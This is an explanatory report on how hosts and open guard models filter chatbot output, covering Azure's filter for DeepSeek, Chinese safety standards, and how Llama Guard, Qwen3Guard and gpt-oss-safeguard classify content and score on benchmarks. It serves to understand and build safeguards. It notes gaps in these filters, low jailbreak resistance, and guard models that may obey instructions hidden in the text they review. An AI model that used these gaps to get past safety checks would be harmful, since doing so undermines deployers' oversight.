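A company that hosts DeepSeek's weights on its own servers doesn't use DeepSeek's filter unless it builds a copy. It can add its own filter, with different rules, or leave filtering to its customers.

Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* announced that the company's content filter would be on by default for R1 and that customers could opt out. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes the filter for models that Microsoft runs and customers reach through the older version of its Foundry portal. The filter looks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It rates text in each category as safe, low, medium or high, and by default blocks text rated medium or above.

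Customers can turn the filter off during setup or later, without the approval that Microsoft requires for OpenAI's models. Some customers of the Chinese models may have no filter without realising it, because if they use any API other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, the filter doesn't run unless they add it themselves. Microsoft may also charge separately for filtering, in which case customers can save money by going without it, as they can with DeepSeek's optional review.

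Microsoft has a particular reason to filter DeepSeek's models. It says on the Azure page for V3.1, *DeepSeek-V3.1* (2025), that it and outside researchers found the model "less aligned than other models", with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. It recommends that customers keep the filter and test their own systems. On the page for DeepSeek's updated R1, Microsoft says that the model's written reasoning may be more harmful than its final answer, and suggests that customers consider hiding the reasoning.

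Azure's default filter and DeepSeek's risk control system cover different things. DeepSeek's eleven standards include fraud, hacking and predictions of market crashes, none of which clearly falls under Azure's four categories of hate, sex, violence and self-harm. A phishing email, for example, could well pass Azure's default filter. DeepSeek's standards also cover "counter-mainstream culture" and conflict with local policies, which Azure's categories don't include. A customer who moves from DeepSeek's service to Azure may therefore get less protection against some crimes and more freedom to discuss politics.

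It is harder to tell whether other hosts use a filter. Huawei Cloud (2025) offers R1 and V3 through an API, and its documentation lists filtering among the reasons an answer may end. That doesn't prove a filter is running, because the list may have been copied from elsewhere. R1's licence lets a host offer the model without a filter if the laws of the host's country allow it.

### One's own machine

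Someone who runs the weights themselves has no filter unless they install one. The largest models are usually too big for a home computer. The August 2026 version of V4-Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters, and its files take up 893 gigabytes, according to Willison. Most people who want to run it in full will have to rent servers.

On Azure's hosted version, Microsoft runs the model and the filter, and the customer sends prompts. If the customer rents a server instead, they install the model and choose all the software around it. Two people could therefore use identical hardware from the same cloud company, one with a filter on by default and the other with no filter.

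### Why developers put safety in the service

One engineering reason for using a filter is that a host can change it, or vary it by country, without retraining the model. A filter can also stay in place when the model changes. DeepSeek updated the models behind its API more than ten times between March 2025 and October 2026, including two updates a week apart in September 2025. Each update could introduce new gaps in what the model refuses. An external filter still gives the company one layer of protection, although a new model may produce harmful answers that the filter wasn't built to recognise.

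Chinese companies also have a legal reason to filter. China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services govern services offered to the public. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, explains what providers must do in practice. Providers must assess the safety of their services and submit the results when they file with the authorities.

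A fuller national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are among the organisations that drafted it. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard rather than a mandatory one, but the authorities can use it when they review and test services. State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the English translation is titled, calls for the following test materials and tools:

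- A library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the provider updates at least once a week.
- At least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 kinds of risk, with monthly updates.
- At least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, also with monthly updates.
- Classification models that cover all 31 kinds of risk.

These items are in an appendix of reference methods for assessing safety. The main text requires providers to use keywords, classification models and other means to check what users enter. Providers must also announce rules for suspending service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" content.

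A company could hardly retrain a large model every week to keep up with a changing word list, so it practically has to put weekly updates in a filter. DeepSeek's 2025 filter closely fits these requirements, though the company may have chosen a keyword list simply to save computing power.

The test includes questions that a model should answer, so that providers can't pass by refusing everything sensitive. These questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Under the standard, providers should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

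Eight of the 31 kinds of risk concern violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, threats to national unity, terrorism and violence. Nine concern discrimination, five concern business conduct such as intellectual property, seven concern the rights of other people, and two concern accuracy and reliability in sensitive services such as medicine. The list has no separate entry for malware or for chemical and biological weapons, though a catch-all entry covers other content that the law prohibits. In its 2024 document, TC260 tells providers to pay attention to these dangers, but a provider could work hard to satisfy the standard and still have a filter that is weak on weapons or hacking.

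The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation of the 2025 standard, doubts whether the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

### Do the Chinese rules reach released weights?

The 2025 standard "applies to service providers conducting activities related to GenAI services." It defines a service provider as an organisation or individual that offers generative AI services through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc.", which covers apps and APIs. A folder of weights on Hugging Face is neither kind of interface, so publishing weights alone does not seem to make a developer a service provider. The word "etc." leaves some room for argument, but the rest of the standard concerns things that only someone running a service can do,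 such as handling complaints and suspending users.

Someone who downloads the weights and uses them privately isn't a provider either, because the standard defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public. A company that builds a public chatbot from the same weights is a provider and takes on the duties itself. DeepSeek tells API customers who serve the public to turn on the stricter review and to meet their own obligations on content review, model registration and labelling.

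The 2024 document covers only services to the public within mainland China. The 2025 definition drops that limit, but a Chinese standard would have little practical force over a company in Paris with no Chinese users.

Two parts of the standard bear more directly on the weights. The first requires at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's output to be free of all 31 kinds of risk. This applies to what the model produces before any other processing, so a provider can't meet the requirement by filtering out bad answers. If a company improves its model to reach 90 percent and then publishes the same weights, people who download them benefit too.

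DeepSeek's own results suggest that R1 without a filter would have struggled to meet this requirement. It gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of plain questions, well above the 10 percent the standard allows. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek used its own questions and definitions, and R1 came out before the 2025 standard.

The standard also covers models that run on a user's device, such as an assistant on a phone. The provider must include a security module that uses keyword libraries to review the model's output, and must update those libraries when the device is online. So the standard does sometimes require a filter to come with a model. But these rules again apply to a service provider, which must also activate the service through official channels. Someone who downloads weights from Hugging Face has no such provider, and these rules don't require DeepSeek to include a filter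 with them.

### American companies filter too

American companies also put classifiers around the models they host. With GPT-5, OpenAI added checks for hazardous information, described in its *Safety checks*. If a user may be breaking its rules, OpenAI can hold back an answer until further checks are complete, and the user sees nothing if the answer fails. According to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, Azure applies filtering and lists of blocked terms by default to every OpenAI model except Whisper, which transcribes speech.

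These filters also make mistakes. A customer posting as dw-eastwind (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, reported that Azure had blocked a routine search for a gas detection tube, a workplace safety device. The customer suspected that the filter had reacted to a chemical name in the product's title. This is one person's account, but such errors are to be expected when a filter detects a dangerous word and has little context.

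The companies differ in which models' weights they release. OpenAI has not released GPT-5 for download, so its users have to go through the servers of OpenAI or a partner such as Microsoft, where a filter can check what they ask. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V4-Pro and run it outside DeepSeek's servers. People can also download OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and run them without any of the classifiers on OpenAI's API.

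## How do released guard models decide what to block?

Anyone who runs a model without a filter can add one by downloading a guard model and writing software that acts on its labels. Three widely known families are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. They differ mostly in where the rules are stored, which determines whether a deployer can change a rule by editing text or has to retrain the guard model.

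To compare guard models on a borderline request, suppose a user asks a chatbot for a fake bank email to test whether their employees can spot a phishing scam. Companies do run such tests, but an email that works for a test would also work for theft. Nothing in the request proves which the user intends, so the label depends on the rules and on how the guard model handles doubt.

### Llama Guard puts the list of hazards in the prompt

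*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) criticizes existing moderation services for each enforcing a fixed policy, running only on their owners' servers, and treating a user's question and a chatbot's answer as the same kind of text. The Meta team instead trained Llama 2 7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, to classify conversations.

Each time Llama Guard runs, its prompt contains an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, a numbered list of hazards, the conversation, and the format for the reply. The first line of the reply must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line gives the numbers of the hazards involved. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the question safe and the answer unsafe, under "criminal planning".

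Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 hazard categories for the current version, Llama Guard 4, from violent crimes (S1) to abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a chatbot run programs (S14). The fake bank email would come under S2, non-violent crimes, because the description of S2 mentions fraud and scams. The description has no exception for staff training, so Llama Guard might reply "unsafe" and "S2". A deployer who sells security training could add a sentence to the description to allow simulated scams.

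Other entries may also need editing. S6 covers any specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which would rule out a lot of what people ask chatbots about. Under the 2023 list, if a user expressed an intent to harm themselves, any reply that didn't link to health resources counted as unsafe, even if it was entirely supportive.

### Turning the first word into a score

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. "Safe" and "unsafe" were each a single token for the original Llama Guard, so the first token of its reply contained the whole verdict. Software can use the probability that this token is "unsafe" as a score. Microsoft's catalogue page for a later version, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes the same method, with a threshold that turns the score into a decision.

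If the request for the fake bank email gets a score of 0.4, a model that outputs the more likely word will write "safe". The deployer of a homework helper for teenagers could set the threshold at 0.3 and block the request. The security training company could set it at 0.7, which would let through some messages the model would have labeled unsafe. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

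A guard model's score reflects how its training examples were worded and labelled, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40 percent of such requests come from criminals. A deployer needs some labelled messages from their own users to find a sensible threshold.

The ordinary score covers the whole hazard list. To get a score for one hazard, a deployer can run the model with only that hazard in the prompt, as Inan and colleagues did in their tests. The deployer could then set a lower threshold for weapons than for fraud. Covering the current list this way takes 14 runs, though each run has to produce only one token.

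### How Llama Guard learned to read the list

Inan and colleagues built the original training set from the opening prompts of conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. One of Meta's internal models wrote answers to them, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house red team (people who normally attack models to find their weaknesses) labelled both the prompts and the answers. This produced only 13,997 labelled pairs, and the researchers kept a quarter of them for testing.

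This set had 3,915 prompts about criminal planning, but only 166 about guns and illegal weapons and 89 about self-harm. On the rare subjects, Llama Guard must depend heavily on what Llama 2 had already learned.

A model trained with one fixed list could learn to ignore the list and just recognise the kind of text that the red team flagged. To prevent this, the team changed the list from one training example to the next. Sometimes they removed hazards that the text didn't involve and kept the label. Other times they removed every hazard that it did involve and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the numbers on the list. A request for help with a burglary was therefore labelled unsafe if criminal planning was on the list and safe if it wasn't, so the model had to use the list to get both right.

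This training covered dropping a hazard but not adding one. For a new hazard, Llama Guard has only the deployer's description and its general knowledge. Inan and colleagues report success with new policies without further training. They also describe putting two to four examples for each hazard in the prompt, including harmless ones that look harmful.

Llama Guard accepts custom risk categories, and Meta tells developers that they can change both the categories and their descriptions. Two later papers describe it as less flexible. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists every version of Llama Guard as lacking custom risk categories, and *RePolicy* (2026), on safeguards for AI agents, groups it with guards that have predefined categories. A deployer would still have to test how well Llama Guard follows an unfamiliar category.

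### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta has rebuilt Llama Guard on each new generation of its general models. According to *TRACE*, version 2 used Llama 3, and version 3 followed in the same year, 2024, in sizes of 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. The smaller model suits phones and similar devices.

By version 3, Llama Guard had replaced the six hazards in its first paper with 13 from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* documentation lists those 13 for the small model. The larger model adds code interpreter abuse as a 14th and covers eight languages.

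Llama Guard 4, from 2025, has 12 billion parameters and reads both images and text. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. In Scout, every token passes through one shared sub-network, or expert, and a router also sends it through a few of the many others. Meta removed the router and kept only the shared expert, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b*. The resulting model fits on a single GPU.

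Llama Guard 4 can classify an image only together with the text of a prompt. Meta says it optimised the model for English, and that developers who use it in other languages are responsible for testing it in those languages. NVIDIA lists "multilingual text support", but a deployer whose users write in Somali or Khmer should probably go by Meta's warning.

Llama Guard 4 seems to have no successor yet, as Meta's documentation calls it the company's latest safeguard model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta published the weights of a newer general model, which has 30 billion parameters and is meant for local use. People who run that model can still use Llama Guard 4 with it, because a guard model needs only a conversation's text and images. But Meta designed Llama Guard 4 to work with Llama 4, and the newer model may make mistakes that the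 guard model's training didn't cover.

### Qwen3Guard-Gen adds a label for doubtful cases

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two kinds of guard model, each with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard-Gen works much like Llama Guard. It receives instructions, a list of categories and a conversation, and writes its verdict as text. But it has three labels to choose from:

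- "Safe" is for content that is generally safe in most situations.
- "Unsafe" is for content that is generally harmful in most situations.
- "Controversial" is for content whose harm depends on the context, or on which people or companies might disagree.

The guard model then outputs the category. When it classifies an answer, it adds a third line recording whether the chatbot refused. This helps a deployer count the chatbot's refusals separately from the filter's blocks.

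Alibaba's guard model checks both prompts and answers for eight categories: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright. A ninth category, jailbreaks, applies only to prompts. Alibaba defines the political category as deliberate false information about governments, historical events or public figures. As written, this definition covers much less political content than China's 2025 standard directs providers to control.

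The published instructions list the category names but not these definitions. Qwen3Guard-Gen must have learned the definitions from its training examples, so a deployer has no description to edit. The security training company can't simply add an exception for staff tests, as it could with Llama Guard. It could try rewriting the instructions, but the Qwen Team acknowledges that the model has no way to adapt to different policies or regions.

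### Where 1.19 million examples came from

Qwen3Guard-Gen was trained on over 1.19 million examples, about 85 times as many as Meta labelled for the first Llama Guard. Having people write and label that many would have cost too much, so language models did most of the writing and labelling.

To produce prompts, the Qwen Team started from a few examples in each category and had language models write more, sometimes around given keywords. The team also made pairs of similar sentences with opposite labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard model wouldn't learn to treat "how to make" as a sign of danger.

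Harmful answers were harder to get because models with safety training rarely write them, so the team used Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which lacks that training. It also collected reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1, since their reasoning can contain harmful material even when the final answer is harmless.

Several Qwen models voted on the labels used to train Qwen3Guard-Gen. Their combined labels agreed well with a set that people had annotated, with an F1 score above 0.9. But Qwen3Guard-Gen largely learned to reproduce the labels of other Qwen models, so if they all misclassified a certain kind of request, the vote wouldn't correct the error.

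Alibaba says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages. Chinese and English make up almost half of the training data, and the team used machine translation to add 15 other languages. For most of the 119, the guard model depends on the underlying Qwen3 model's ability in the language.

### How two skewed models find the controversial cases

People had labelled few examples as controversial, so the Qwen Team needed another way to find them. It had noticed that the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in the training data changes how readily a model flags borderline text. The team used this effect as follows:

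1. It split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. It trained two models on half A, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. One of the resulting models flagged borderline text readily and the other was more tolerant.
3. Both models labelled half B. If they agreed on an example, it kept the label they gave it. If they disagreed, it became "controversial".
4. The team repeated the process with the halves swapped, so that no model labelled text that it had trained on.

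Two such models could easily label the fake bank email differently. The stricter model might flag it as a scam, while the more tolerant one might label it safe because of its stated purpose. If so, the request would enter the final training data as controversial.

This procedure finds examples near a model's dividing line between safe and unsafe, which are not necessarily examples that people would argue about. The two models might also label an oddly phrased but harmless question differently. The team later cleaned the labels using the larger Qwen3-32B as a teacher, which improved the results slightly. But "controversial" may still sometimes mean only that a text was hard for the models to classify.

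Deployers decide what to do with the label. Their software treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The guard model runs the same way in both modes, so a deployer can use strict mode for one group of users and loose mode for another, or send controversial cases to a person.

A deployer could also use different modes for prompts and answers. The Qwen Team observes that some safety datasets flag borderline prompts, while others let them through on the assumption that the model will answer responsibly. With loose mode for prompts and strict mode for answers, the request for a fake bank email would reach the chatbot. The filter would then judge the email itself, which is better evidence of the likely harm than the request.

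### Qwen3Guard-Stream checks an answer as the model writes it

Qwen3Guard-Gen and Llama Guard normally read a finished answer. A host can withhold the answer until the check finishes, which makes users wait, or show it and perhaps retract it later, as DeepSeek's service does. Qwen3Guard-Stream is for hosts that want to show text immediately and stop partway if it turns harmful.

For each token it reads, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which represents the text so far. An ordinary model uses the last layer's hidden state to predict the next token. Qwen3Guard-Stream passes it to two small classifiers, called heads. One head judges the user's prompt as a whole, once the guard model has read its final token. The other judges the answer after every token. Both compute the severity in the same way:

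severity = softmax(W₂ · LayerNorm(W₁ · h))

Here h is the hidden state, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers learned during training. LayerNorm rescales the intermediate result. Softmax turns the output into probabilities for safe, controversial and unsafe, which add up to 1. To determine the category, each head uses another table in place of W₂.

Qwen3Guard-Stream keeps its earlier computations, so it processes each token only once. Qwen3Guard-Gen could also check an unfinished answer, but it would have to reread the answer from the start each time. The Qwen Team simulated this by giving it the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens. For a 320-token answer, Qwen3Guard-Gen would read 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens of answer text, compared with 320 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and the gap widens as answers get longer.

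### Finding the first unsafe token

To train the head that judges answers, the Qwen Team needed to know where each harmful answer becomes harmful. Each training example had only one label for the whole answer, and people often disagree about the exact word where the harm starts, so the team used other models to find it.

In the first test, a harmful answer is cut off after some token, and several language models each continue the text from there. Qwen3Guard-Gen then labels every completed answer. If it labels at least 85 percent of them unsafe or controversial (17 of 20, for example), the token at the cut-off point is flagged. The team chose 85 percent because it matched human annotations well in early experiments.

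This test alone would often put the boundary too early. If someone asks for a fake bank email without mentioning a staff test, and the answer begins "Subject: Your account", most continuations would be phishing emails because of the request, even though those three words are harmless. The team therefore added a second test, in which the large model Qwen3-235B-A22B judges only the text up to the cut-off. It would presumably pass "Subject: Your account" as safe and flag the text as unsafe at around the point where the email asks for a password.

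The team found the first token that both tests flagged as unsafe. They labelled every token before it safe, and gave that token and all later ones the label of the whole answer.

Because the head outputs a label after every token, even rare mistakes add up. If it wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, and the mistakes were independent, a harmless answer of 500 tokens would have a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm. In its tests, the Qwen Team therefore counted an answer as flagged only when two tokens in a row were labeled unsafe or controversial. Under the same assumptions, this would reduce the chance to about 0.05 percent. The real benefit must be smaller, because a head that mislabels one token is likely to mislabel the next.

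The example code on Qwen's page for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream prints a verdict for each token but doesn't include the two-token rule. Deployers have to add that rule and the code that stops the answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream takes the tokens that Qwen3 models use, so deployers whose chatbot divides text differently, such as a DeepSeek model, also have to convert its output as it arrives.

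A guard that judges an answer before it is finished can also miss context that comes later. A good reply to the request for a staff test might print the fake email first and then explain its warning signs. Qwen3Guard-Gen would judge both parts together, while Qwen3Guard-Stream might stop the answer before the explanation. A deployer could instruct the chatbot to put the explanation first, but that wouldn't help with every subject.

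When the guard model flags something, the chatbot can try again instead of stopping. The Qwen Team also connected Qwen3Guard-Stream to CARE, which deletes the flagged passage and allows up to five retries. The retries made users wait for about 70 extra tokens on average when the chatbot answered directly, and 101 when it reasoned first.

### gpt-oss-safeguard reads the deployer's own policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b. Each takes a written policy and some text to classify, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a conclusion. The deployer writes the policy and decides which labels the model can use. The policy can cover subjects other than safety. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, or that a review site could use it to find fake reviews.

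For the fake bank email, the security training company could write a policy that allows simulated phishing emails for staff tests if they use an invented bank and a placeholder link, and blocks emails that imitate a real bank or ask for passwords at a working address. The guard model would then check the request, or preferably the finished email, against each condition. This policy would make the permitted emails less useful to a thief, although no policy can show whether the user really has any employees.

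Llama Guard also accepts edited rules, but it mostly learned to apply one particular list. OpenAI trained its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, on the more general task of applying a policy. OpenAI rewarded the tool when its label matched human experts' judgment, and so it learned to reason from the policy to the label. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight version of this approach, but doesn't give the number of training examples or list the policies.

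gpt-oss-safeguard is most useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has had time to collect examples. A deployer can describe a new scam in a paragraph and start testing that day, whereas an ordinary classifier might need thousands of labelled messages before it could recognise the scam.

Deployers can also read the model's reasoning to find out why it blocked something, and rewrite any sentence in their policy that caused a wrong decision. But the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the deployer's policy, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

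The text under review might contain instructions, such as a line telling the guard model to label everything as safe. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models to prioritize system and developer instructions over those in a user's message. But in most of OpenAI's tests of this ability, they did worse than the general gpt-oss models they came from, so deployers can't assume they will ignore instructions hidden in an email or a chat.

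### What the reasoning costs

Llama Guard can give its verdict in one token, but gpt-oss-safeguard has to write out its reasoning first. Deployers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, depending on how long they are willing to wait. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard are also large. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the bigger one has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token. It fits on a single H100, an expensive data-centre GPU. The smaller one has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion per token.

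OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still label content more accurately than gpt-oss-safeguard, which uses more computing. For a risk that is common and changes slowly, the older method may therefore be cheaper and more accurate.

To save computing, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines. It tunes them for high recall, so they pass on nearly everything that could be harmful, along with plenty that isn't. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16 percent of all the computing in some of OpenAI's launches. The company often starts a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the product.

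The reasoning model can't catch anything that the small classifier misses. If the classifier sends 98 percent of harmful messages to the reasoning model, and the reasoning model catches 90 percent of those, together they catch about 88 percent. DeepSeek's 2025 filter had the same structure, with a keyword list in place of the classifier.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) questions whether reasoning is worth the extra computation. The researchers trained a small classifier that reads a text once and gives a label, and it performed about as well as a much larger guard model that reasons first. They suggest that existing tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, or that moderation may not need it. The experiments cover fixed questions, such as whether a prompt is harmful. They provide less evidence about applying a policy that the guard model has never seen, which is the main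 reason to use gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Newer guard models combine a written policy with a quick score

Several guard models from 2026 let deployers write the policy and return an answer without generating reasoning first. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* describes one from the French company Mistral. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, reads text and images, and runs on a single consumer GPU. For each rule, the deployer supplies some context, the content to check and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. The model returns the probability of "yes", which the deployer can compare with a threshold, as with Llama Guard's score.

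PolicyLM, a small 1.7-billion-parameter model from the company Musubi, reads a written policy and scores several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat, according to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. All three write for ROOST, a non-profit that promotes open safety tools and worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. Ponak reports that the vast majority of open guard models released or added to ROOST's collection in 2026 adapt to a deployer's policy. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, one of the test models listed in *RePolicy*, also judges text against given criteria.

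*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) objects that such designs often make the policy's author responsible for getting the answer right. ROOST's own experience offers some support for this, since Ponak found that Shieldstral did better with detailed policies than with short ones. A small company whose policy asks only "Does this help with fraud?" has not decided the hard part of the fake bank email. The guard model will still return an answer, probably based on what it learned about fraud in training.

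YuFeng-XGuard's model assesses the risk in a text, and a separate, adjustable policy determines what to do about it. *TRACE* lists versions of the model with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, both built on Qwen3 and trained on 2.8 million examples. ROOST's approach is to share well-written policies, so that a deployer can start from one that somebody else has already tested. Sharing policies seems more practical help for a deployer who has already chosen a guard model.

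The table compares the main designs, with the licence information for Llama Guard 4 taken from NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. The others use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially.

| | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard-Gen | Qwen3Guard-Stream | gpt-oss-safeguard | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Hazard list and conversation, with or without images | Fixed category names and conversation | Prompt, then the answer token by token | Written policy and text | Context, yes-or-no question, and text or images |
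| Output | Safe or unsafe, with categories; a score is available | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with categories; for answers, also whether the chatbot refused | Severity and category for the prompt and for each answer token | Reasoning and a conclusion | Probability of "yes" |
| Who sets the policy | Meta by default; the deployer can edit it | Alibaba; the deployer chooses strict or loose mode | Alibaba; the deployer chooses strict or loose mode | The deployer | The deployer |
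| When it acts | Before or after the answer | Before or after the answer | Before and during the answer | Before or after the answer, or later in the background | Before or after the answer |
| Parameters | 12 billion | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 21 or 117 billion | 3 billion |
| Licence | Llama 4 Community License | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

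## How reliable are released guard models?

The Qwen Team tested Qwen3Guard-Gen and several competitors on seven sets of English prompts and seven of English answers. The competitors included WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, and PolyGuard, a moderation model for 17 languages. The table shows average F1 scores out of 100. The scores in the two fixed-mode rows are averages of the team's scores for each set.

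| Guard model | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode on each set | 90.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, always strict | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, always loose | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| PolyGuard | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| WildGuard | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.9 | 67.5 |

Qwen3Guard scores 90.0 on prompts, three points above PolyGuard. But the team used whichever mode scored higher on each set of prompts, loose mode for two sets and strict mode for five. Using either mode for all seven sets would put Qwen3Guard slightly below PolyGuard. On answers, the choice of mode matters less, and Qwen3Guard leads in both modes.

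The 90.0 is still somewhat useful, because a deployer who labels a few hundred of their own messages can find out which mode suits them and then use only that one. But the competitors had one setting each, and adjusting their thresholds for each test set might have raised their scores too. *PGuard*, a November 2026 paper on a competing design, keeps Qwen3Guard in strict mode throughout, which makes its comparison easier to interpret.

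### Many errors are disagreements about the rules

Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes differ only in how they treat "controversial" text, but their scores differ widely because the test sets follow different labeling rules. On Aegis, whose labels are strict, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, a set of questions people asked an open-source chatbot, it scores 68.9 in strict and 82.8 in loose.

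A low score can therefore mean that a guard model follows different rules from the people who labelled the test. In an example from *CourtGuard* (2026), an answer in a public dataset recommends cinnamon and raw egg for regulating blood sugar. The dataset labels the answer safe, but CourtGuard, a system that judges text against written policies, labels it unsafe because its policy forbids presenting false information as fact. Either label could be right, depending on the deployer's policy.

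The largest disagreement is about politics. Alibaba has an in-house set of 1,412 Chinese prompts on politically sensitive topics and labels 862 of the prompts harmful. On this set, Qwen3Guard-8B scores 88.6 in strict mode, PolyGuard 48.3, Llama Guard 3 19.8 and Llama Guard 4 18.9. Llama Guard 3's score means that it flagged only about one in nine of the prompts Alibaba considers harmful.

Llama Guard 3 probably misses the political prompts because Meta's rules don't prohibit most of them. The Qwen Team could have checked this by adding Alibaba's political category to Llama Guard's hazard list, but it doesn't report doing so. Weakness in Chinese explains little of the problem, since the model still scores 70.3 on a Chinese translation of WildGuard's test prompts, compared with 76.4 on the English originals.

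Under Alibaba's definition, the content must be "demonstrably untrue" and risk "public deception or social harm". Many people outside China would also want to block some of this content. But Alibaba's annotators or models decided which statements about a government or a historical event are untrue. Since the set is in-house, outsiders can't easily check whether its labels follow the definition or go further.

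Even Qwen3Guard classifies many of these prompts as borderline. Its score drops to 72.3 in loose mode, slightly below the 76 that flagging every prompt would score.

The political prompts also account for much of Qwen3Guard's lead in Chinese. It averages 85.1 on the three sets of Chinese prompts, compared with 68.4 for PolyGuard. Without the political set, the averages are 83.4 and 78.5, and Qwen3Guard's lead disappears if it has to stay in strict mode. A deployer who picks Qwen3Guard for its Chinese results is partly choosing Alibaba's political rules, and can loosen those rules but can't rewrite them.

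### How quickly the streaming version reacts

Qwen3Guard-Stream checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it and is meant to flag harmful text soon after it begins. To test this, the Qwen Team asked people to mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 answers. The guard model's first flag fell in the marked sentence in about 86 percent of them. The team had removed answers on which the annotators disagreed, so the result applies to fairly clear cases.

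Reasoning text is harder for guard models to check because it is long and informal. In 569 samples that included a model's reasoning, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the harmful content within 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred English words, about 66.8 percent of the time. A host that displays reasoning could therefore show a paragraph of harmful text before stopping it, and possibly more in the remaining third of cases.

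Checking text before it is complete is somewhat less accurate. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version averages 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads finished text. The 4-billion-parameter streaming version scores slightly higher than the 8-billion one, at 81.8, so the larger model has no obvious benefit here.

The team also tested how much safer the CARE retry system makes a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, when the 4-billion-parameter version of the guard supplies the flags. On 2,000 harmful prompts, the share of responses that a large Qwen model judged safe rose from 47.5 to 85.7 percent when the chatbot answered directly, and from 43.8 to 72.0 percent when it reasoned first. A second judge, WildGuard, rated 95.7 and 88.9 percent of the filtered responses safe. The filter helped a great deal according to both judges, but their ratings of the filtered responses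 differ by 10 to 17 points.

### OpenAI's test with several policies at once

OpenAI used a stricter scoring rule for gpt-oss-safeguard. It gave the model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's label was right under every policy. The 120b version got 46.3 percent of items right and the 20b version 43.6 percent, compared with 52.2 percent for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner. The general gpt-oss models got about 32 percent, so the extra training in applying policies helped.

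These scores understate the accuracy of individual labels, because one wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. If there were five, and errors on them were independent, a score of 46.3 percent would mean that about 86 percent of individual labels were right. With ten policies, it would mean about 93 percent. A deployer with many policies can still expect at least one wrong label on many items.

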